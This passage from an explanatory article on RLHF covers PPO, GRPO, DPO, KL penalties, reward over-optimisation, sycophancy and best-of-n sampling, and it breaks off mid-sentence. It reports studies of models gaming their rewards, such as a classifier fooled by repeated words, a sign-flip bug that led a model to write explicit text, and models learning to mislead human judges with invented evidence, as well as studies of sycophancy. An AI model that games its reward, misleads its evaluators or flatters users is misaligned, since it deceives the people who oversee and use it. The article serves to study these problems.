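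Large training systems also run many copies of the policy at once to generate answers faster. Lambert describes a common arrangement in which some chips, the "actors", generate answers while others, the "learners", update the weights and send them to the actors. An actor may briefly have older weights than the learners until the next update arrives, but the system doesn't vary the weights at random. It replaces each actor's weights with the next version regardless of how that actor's answers scored.

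### Group relative policy optimisation

The value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computing time. It is also hard to train, because the reward model normally scores only the finished answer, while the value network has to make a prediction at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value network. Instead, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score is the baseline.

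For each answer i in the group, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a group of ten contains five "Zuma" answers, three "Ramaphosa" answers and two with advice. The average reward is again 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.78, so the advantages are −0.90, +0.38 and +1.66 respectively. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The rest of the update follows PPO, including the clipping.

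Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare correct answers. When 32 of 64 answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. When only one of the 64 is correct, its advantage is about 7.9. Lambert notes that some researchers drop the division to avoid this bias, though the bias may help a model learn from a rare success on a hard problem. If all 64 answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

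DeepSeek's researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They used about 144,000 maths questions and groups of 64 answers, and took one step per batch, so clipping had little effect. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that wasn't part of the reinforcement learning data.

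The part of this training that most resembles Grey's exam is a GRPO group, where many attempts are scored and the better ones are reinforced. But a single model wrote all 64 attempts with the same weights, and they differ only because sampling picked different words. The low-scoring answers also affect the update, which makes the model less likely to write similar text. The system then discards the whole group, including the good answers, and the updated model writes a new one.

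### What RLHF did for InstructGPT

InstructGPT was the first widely known demonstration of this on a general-purpose language model. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights, all starting from GPT-3. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then PPO against the 6-billion-weight reward model. The value network started as a copy of that reward model. The researchers also mixed some ordinary text prediction into the PPO updates to stop the models getting worse at older language tests.

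InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 reflects both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The fairest measure of reinforcement learning alone is the comparison with a model of the same size that stopped after supervised fine-tuning. Judges preferred InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time, so learning from scores added something that imitating demonstrations had not. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original judges did.

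The 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 because it did what customers asked, which GPT-3 often failed to do. The win doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. The prompts used in the comparison also favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it, but the results changed little with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

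Other results were mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but more when it asked for toxicity. They showed no clear improvement on tests of social bias.

Some of the effects of training carried over to tasks that the training data hardly covered. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog, while GPT-3 responded to the same request with more story prompts. InstructGPT still accepted false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

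Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Which algorithms do companies use now?

PPO was the standard choice in early RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun list Anthropic's first helpful and harmless assistants and Meta's Llama 2 among the systems that used it. They say the resources PPO requires are one reason for the interest in methods such as DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

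It is hard to tell which algorithms the leading American companies use today. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals but doesn't name an algorithm. By contrast, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) confirms that DeepSeek used GRPO for its main chatbot model. The company used GRPO again for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. Much of that training rewards success at a task rather than people's preferences, but it updates the weights in the same way.

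Lambert writes that reasoning models can produce 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer, so a system that waits for the slowest answer leaves most of its chips idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the policy while the model is still generating other answers. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model for coding and agent work, describes new asynchronous algorithms.

In long answers, clipping can also stop a rare token that matters to the reasoning from contributing to the update, if its probability ratio moves outside the permitted range. Lambert describes two variants of GRPO that deal with this differently. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer, while CISPO limits the weight given to each token but still lets it contribute to the update.

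According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek has since added on-policy distillation, which it uses in DeepSeek-V4. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every possible next token. Unlike Grey's teacher bot, which could only mark the test, this teacher provides a detailed target at each token, and gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards it.

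## What does the objective function decide?

Gradient descent and PPO determine how the weights move, while the objective function determines which changes count as improvements. A chatbot's training uses three objectives in turn:

| Stage | Objective | What improves it | What makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Lower −ln p for each next token | Probabilities that match the training text | Whether that text is true or useful |
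| Reward model | Lower −ln P for each judge's choice | A higher score for the answer the judge preferred | Why the judge preferred it, and whether either answer was good |
| Reinforcement learning | Raise the reward, minus a penalty for distance from the reference model | High-scoring answers that the reference model could plausibly have written | Anything the reward model fails to detect |

The text-prediction objective can conflict with what users want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but should not repeat it as fact half the time. But if half of the relevant training text contains the error, the text-prediction loss is lowest when the model repeats it half the time.

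The second objective can also miss what the developers had in mind. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, the instructions told judges to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively, but the researchers disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that judges who wanted to work fast picked whatever was copied. The reward model learned to predict the judges' choices because that was all its objective measured.

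### Reward minus a penalty

The objective for the reinforcement learning stage is

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is a prompt from the training set, and y is an answer that the policy π writes to it.
- r(x,y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- E[…] is the average over the prompts and the policy's answers.
- π_ref is the reference model, the frozen copy from before this stage.
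- KL(π‖π_ref) is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.
- β is a positive number that the developers choose. It sets how many points of reward one unit of KL divergence costs.

During training, the software subtracts β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) from the score of each answer the policy writes. If the policy has raised an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the logarithm is 0.69, so with β at 1, a score of 2 becomes a reward of 1.31.

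*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. The judges were rating only the text's style, so the penalty also served to keep it coherent. An extreme case of over-optimisation occurred when the researchers removed the penalty and trained GPT-2 to score highly with a program that detects positive reviews. The model continued different passages with the same gibberish, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the program rated such text 99.97% positive.

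### The best policy for a given reward

It is possible to work out exactly which policy maximises this objective. Take one prompt, and call r − β · ln(π / π_ref) the net reward of an answer. If one answer had a higher net reward than another, moving a little probability to it would raise the objective. At the optimum, therefore, every answer has the same net reward. Solving for the policy gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

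where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove this by rewriting the objective for each prompt as β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). The policy has no effect on the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy.

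In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results. For the three answers about South Africa's president, this gives:

| | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuma | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Ramaphosa | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
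| Ramaphosa, with advice | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.972 |
| *Average reward* | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| *KL divergence* | | 0 | 0.32 | 1.47 |

With β at 1, each extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. With β at 0.25, it makes the answer 55 times as likely. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer. This limit is the closest the objective comes to picking a single winner, but it still picks among answers rather than models.

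A policy that always gave the top answer would have an average reward of 2 and a KL divergence of 1.61. With β at 1, its objective would be 0.39, lower than the untrained model's 0.70. The best policy reaches 1.03 by sometimes giving the other answers, including the wrong one.

Adding the same number to every reward still changes nothing, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless you know the scale of the rewards.

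### Setting β

For summaries, OpenAI's researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For style tasks, they instead chose a target for the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, because runs with the same β sometimes ended up with quite different divergences. The software raised β slightly when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

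The target distance for cheerful text was 10 units, for continuations of 24 tokens. At that distance, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the original, which is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalising the KL divergence and limiting it lead to the same family of best policies. The paper also compares real training with the formula on safety and summarisation tasks. PPO and GRPO gained substantially less reward than the best policy would have at the same KL divergence. The formula therefore describes what training aims for, and the model developers get may fall well short of it.

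Lambert writes that the penalty has become less common with the move to reasoning models, and that many training programs for them leave it out entirely. Leaving it out is probably less risky when a computer can check the answer, since the reward then doesn't depend on an imperfect model of human taste.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

The formula for the best policy also works backwards. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

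r(x,y) = β · ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x).

Computing Z(x) for a real model is impractical, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replaced the reward model's scores with

s(y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

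which depends only on the policy and the reference model. The gap between two answers' values of s then predicts the judge's choice.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses gradient descent to lower the same loss as in reward model training, but it changes the chatbot's weights instead of a reward model's. It doesn't need a separate reward model, a value network or new answers during training. Strictly speaking, DPO isn't reinforcement learning, although it is designed to reach the same optimum.

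When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both scores are 0 and the prediction is 50%. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the largest effect. In the β = 1 column of the table, s is about 0.97 for the answer with advice and −1.03 for "Zuma". The difference is 2, exactly the same as the difference between their rewards.

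In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker, because the only PPO model they tried did no better than its base model, so they used another method as a stand-in. None of their models had more than 6 billion weights. DPO still became popular, and Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used it or a variant.

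### What DPO gives up

PPO trains on scored answers from the current policy, so it can respond to mistakes as they appear. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, which may come from a different model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts the option of using another model's answers as an advantage, but notes that lowering the DPO loss is not theoretically guaranteed to raise the expected reward. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), DPO may also explore a narrower range of answers, and is particularly prone to favouring long answers and overfitting noisy data.

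Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose a judge prefers the answer with advice over the answer "Zuma", and training lowers the probability of the answer with advice from 0.20 to 0.10 and that of "Zuma" from 0.50 to 0.05. With β at 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, although the preferred answer is now half as likely as before. The plain "Ramaphosa" answer, which wasn't in the pair, now has the remaining 0.85. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists failing to make preferred answers more likely among DPO's known problems, and says that DPO often produces worse models than conventional RLHF.

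The derivation also assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities, but real models can't, because they use the same weights for every prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when no available policy matches the true reward, DPO can reverse the order of people's preferences or lower the average reward. The outcome also becomes very sensitive to which pairs the developers collected. The paper proposes adding extra variables to the loss to reduce the problem.

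### The same training with the wrong sign

In 2019, OpenAI compared two rewards for training models to continue passages from books in a positive tone. One reward came from a program trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews, and the other from people's comparisons of continuations. Judges preferred the model trained on people's comparisons 77% of the time.

The project also produced a more dramatic demonstration by accident. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text people would rate worst. Flipping the reward alone would usually have made the text incoherent, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and together the two changes kept the text close to natural language. OpenAI had instructed the judges to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening was. OpenAI called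 the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

In effect, the objective had become −r − β · KL. For the three answers about South Africa, with β = 1, the best policy under this objective outputs "Zuma" 78% of the time and the answer with advice 4% of the time.

The training algorithm and the judges' task were the same as in a successful run. The judges' care may even have made the result worse, because it taught the reward model what people most disliked. Selection among models would be just as vulnerable to this mistake. If Grey's teacher bot had marked the test with the sign reversed, the builder would have kept the worst students.

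The researchers suggested giving judges a way to stop the training, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line. Any judge who saw what the model was writing could then have used it.

### Adding several rewards together

Developers often want to encourage several qualities at once. A simple way is to multiply each reward by a weight and add the results:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … − β · KL.

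(These weights are settings in the objective, unlike the weights inside the model.)

The separate rewards can come from different sources. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), an AI judge compares two answers on one principle at a time and is told to ignore their other qualities. Others are simple rules. In OpenAI's early experiments, any continuation without a full stop in the right place got a fixed reward of −1 instead of its learned score. OpenAI had scaled the learned scores to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty was substantial but not overwhelming. InstructGPT's objective also included a text prediction term with its own weight.

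The choice of weights can change which answer is best. Suppose developers add a reward for brevity that gives 1 point each to "Zuma" and "Ramaphosa" and none to the longer answer with advice. If this reward's weight is below 1, the answer with advice still has the highest total. If the weight is 1.5, the plain "Ramaphosa" answer has the highest total, with 2.5 points. With β at 1, its probability under the best policy rises from 0.29 to 0.50. "Zuma" also rises, from 0.18 to 0.30, because a weighted sum lets points for brevity make up for a wrong answer.

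The preference data doesn't determine these weights, so the developers choose them. They often try several values, as Rafailov and colleagues did with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Judges influence which answers score well, but not how much their opinion counts relative to a rule about length or a test of whether a program works. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders generally can't see the weights. The weights can matter a great deal to users, as in April 2025, when OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings and released a version of GPT-4o that was excessively flattering.

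### What the objective leaves open

An objective function scores a model's behaviour during training, but it doesn't put a goal into the model. The model doesn't normally receive the score as an input, and it doesn't have to contain a copy of the formula. Whether some models still learn to pursue reward for its own sake is a separate question that matters for safety.

The objective also averages over only the training prompts. It would give the same value to two sets of weights that answer those prompts equally well but behave differently on others. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises.

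*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as better. The models also preferred harmful answers on general questions outside that field, although the loss had never included such questions. Training on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as better did not have this effect. Language models trained on the harmful pairs shifted much less than the reward models did.

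## What happens when the reward is a poor stand-in for what people want?

A reward model learns from answers that some version of the chatbot has already written, and it is most accurate on answers like those. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot write different ones. If the reward model scores an unusual kind of answer too highly, training makes that kind more common. Answers that it scores too low become rarer, so most of the remaining errors are scores that are too high. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after people's satisfaction with the answers has stopped rising.

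A reward for length, for example, may work well until the chatbot's answers are longer than any in the comparisons. After that, extra length may be padding, but it still raises the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and say they had seen trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

### A large reward model in place of people

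Measuring over-optimisation precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. They tried both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

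With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n sampling with a proxy of only 12 million weights gave these results:

| Answers drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
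| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Picking from ten answers gave the right one, but picking from a hundred gave the tornado. The gold model also makes errors, since it scored the pothole slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions like this one are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

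### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the model by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The average gold score R, set to 0 at the start, closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both numbers depend on the method and the reward model. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

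For best-of-n, the gold score R peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and return to 0 when d is 5. Halving β would double both the peak score and the value of d where it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score declines more gradually after it.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, then used it to successfully predict the results for up to 60,000. Both improvement and over-optimisation happened at a much larger KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

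Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably. A larger chatbot, with 6 billion weights, started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

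### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the score can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average true reward is then a fixed share of that score (measuring both from their averages):

share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

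If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Choosing a higher-scoring answer still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. For the true reward to fall, the relationship between score and quality must break down at high scores, as it does in the length example. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to this breakdown and link it to β.

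Selecting among models by the same score would have the same problem, and testing more models would make it more likely that the top model won because of flaws in the score. Best-of-n sampling over-optimises without changing the model's weights, so over-optimisation doesn't require gradient descent.

### What later experiments changed

Later work has found the same basic pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation in RLHF, DPO and selection among answers, and notes that it can begin before training has completed one pass through the preference data. The chatbot's size may matter more than the 2022 experiments suggested. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that, under methods such as DPO, a model with 6.9 billion weights over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

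The 2022 paper had no clear formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could produce rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, raising the score again by as much as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total. For the smallest proxy, a formula with ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

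In their theory, the useful amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and optimising beyond that risks over-optimisation. The same pattern appeared with best-of-n sampling and with an idealised version of the best policy under a KL penalty, which the researchers approximated by reweighting sampled answers. They did not train a chatbot or use human judges.

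Gao and colleagues had also predicted the effect of collecting new comparisons during training. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β · d · ln k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69 βd, the third 0.41 βd and the fourth 0.29 βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a chatbot of 410 million weights and a gold model of 7 billion. Each of the four rounds collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and for most methods the gains faded after the third, much as the logarithm suggests. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked best. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round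 with every method they tried.

### When judges approve wrong answers

A gold model can't reveal mistakes that people make. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known right answers to compare human approval with correctness. In one, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

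The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion weights. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other based on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

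Thirty-five people then judged answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which answers came from the model trained with RLHF. Correctness barely improved with RLHF, but approval did, and the judges made more mistakes:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before RLHF | Judges' error rate after RLHF |
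|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

When the reward came from Chatbot Arena votes, judges accepted more of the model's wrong answers as correct after RLHF. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. After RLHF, the model defended wrong choices with selective or invented evidence. The programs it wrote were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

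Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but persuasive answers earned more reward, and persuasion was apparently easier to learn than correctness on these tasks. The short time limits probably made the judges easier to fool, but paid judges and chatbot users often work quickly too.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sycophancy is another way to win approval without being right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each quality affected which answer people preferred. No single quality changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most influential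 qualities, but truthfulness also helped.

The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096. The bare corrections also gave no details, so part of the 95% may be due to the reward model giving more detailed answers higher scores.

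Newer evidence suggests that human judges are only weakly biased towards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured agreement in three sets of human comparisons. Judges preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in a larger share of pairs than they preferred the one that agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena's and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws judges from five countries. In all three, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally.

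Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate, and many of the largest differences were in such cases. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So it seems to matter a great deal who the judges are and what they are asked to judge.

### Does RLHF make models more sycophantic?

A small bias in the reward can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a user makes a mistake, 20% of the reference model's answers agree with it, and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.25. If each of those answers scores half a point more than any correction, the best policy agrees with the user 65% of the time. If they score half a point less, it agrees only 3% of the time.

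In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this for RLHF and a similar result for best-of-n sampling. To measure the bias in several public reward models, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, sycophancy became more common under best-of-n sampling as n grew, and on the others it became less common. Across all the questions, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

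The results for Claude 2 were more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy, tailoring feedback to the user's tastes and repeating the user's mistakes, were present before its reinforcement learning and increased during it. When they applied best-of-n sampling with the same reward model to an earlier Claude, the responses repeated users' mistakes less often.

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "sycophancy" for different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights, at different stages of training. When a multiple-choice question came with someone's claim about the answer, even the base models shifted towards that claim, and they shifted further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually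 wrong.

The results were different when the researchers challenged the models in conversation. After a model answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. The finished chatbots abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Models already did this after supervised fine-tuning. Training on preferences then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

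RLHF can therefore increase sycophancy, and often does. It can also reduce sycophancy when the reward favours corrections. Sycophancy has other sources too. Without further training, Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models by putting a short profile of the user before the question.

### Which remedies fix which faults?

Developers can limit how far they optimise, improve the reward model or change what it measures:

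| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Answers move too far from those the reward model learned from | Much the same as stopping training earlier (Gao and colleagues) |
| Several reward models together | A single reward model has chance errors | Limited improvement from averaging their scores (Wolf and colleagues, on earlier work) |
| Fresh comparisons | The reward model's data goes out of date | Less over-optimisation over four rounds, but some left (Wolf and colleagues) |
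| Rubrics | Judges reward agreement or style | About 1 point less inappropriate agreement with suitable rubrics, 2 points more with unsuitable ones (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) |
| Checkable rewards | Judges approve wrong answers | Almost no gain in correctness when the check was only two simple tests (Wen and colleagues) |

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty changed the KL divergence at which training ended, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A penalty can still prevent a collapse into gibberish like GPT-2's, but developers need another measure of quality, such as new human judgements, to know how strong to make it.

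An ensemble of several reward models works best when their errors differ. Developers can average the scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest one, so that an answer needs a high score from every reward model. But if all the models were trained on comparisons from the same judges, they may all reward length or flattery. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, is subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". New comparisons can correct errors that the chatbot has learned to exploit, but they don't help when the judges themselves are mistaken.

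A rubric's effect depends on its wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write rubrics for 20 values chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony favoured answers that avoid correcting users "even when the user is factually wrong". They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-weight Llama model for 1,000 steps on each rubric, and on an opposite rubric for each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics, 36.9% with the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Among rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

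A simple instruction can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, best-of-n sampling chose less sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreement with false claims, and work out the smallest deduction that would stop RLHF from increasing such agreement. In the example with a half-point bias, that deduction is half a point. They haven't tested the method in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect both false claims and agreement with them.

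With a checkable reward, the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but the check has to cover what people want. Wen and colleagues deliberately used a weak check to imitate hurried judges. Their result shows that a model can learn to pass a test without learning the task, but because the check was weak, it doesn't show how well a full set of tests would work.

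## Is picking the best of several answers the same as RLHF?

Best-of-n sampling can use the same reward model as RLHF and return similar answers, but it never changes the language model. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes n answers independently, sampling words as usual.
2. The reward model scores every answer.
3. The software returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

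Picking the best of several answers doesn't change the model's weights. If someone asks the question again, the model is just as likely to write a bad answer as before, and the software has to draw and score another n answers. With n = 4, a chatbot writes about four times as much for every question, and the software has to score all four answers. RLHF takes a lot of computation once, during training, and afterwards the model can write a single answer to each question.

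Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe this as a choice between using computation during training and using it on every input. Best-of-n lets developers switch to a new reward model without retraining anything. They can also use it on another company's model, because they need only the model's text, not its weights. Lambert writes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chatbots, which use extra computation on each query.

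### Four draws from the same model

In the earlier example about South Africa's president, the probabilities were 0.5 for "Zuma", 0.3 for the plain "Ramaphosa" answer and 0.2 for the answer with advice. Best-of-4 returns "Zuma" only if all four draws are "Zuma", which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 0.06. It returns the answer with advice if at least one draw is that answer, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. The plain "Ramaphosa" answer has the remaining 0.35. Best-of-4 therefore raises the average reward from 0.70 to 1.53.

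Larger values of n continue the pattern:

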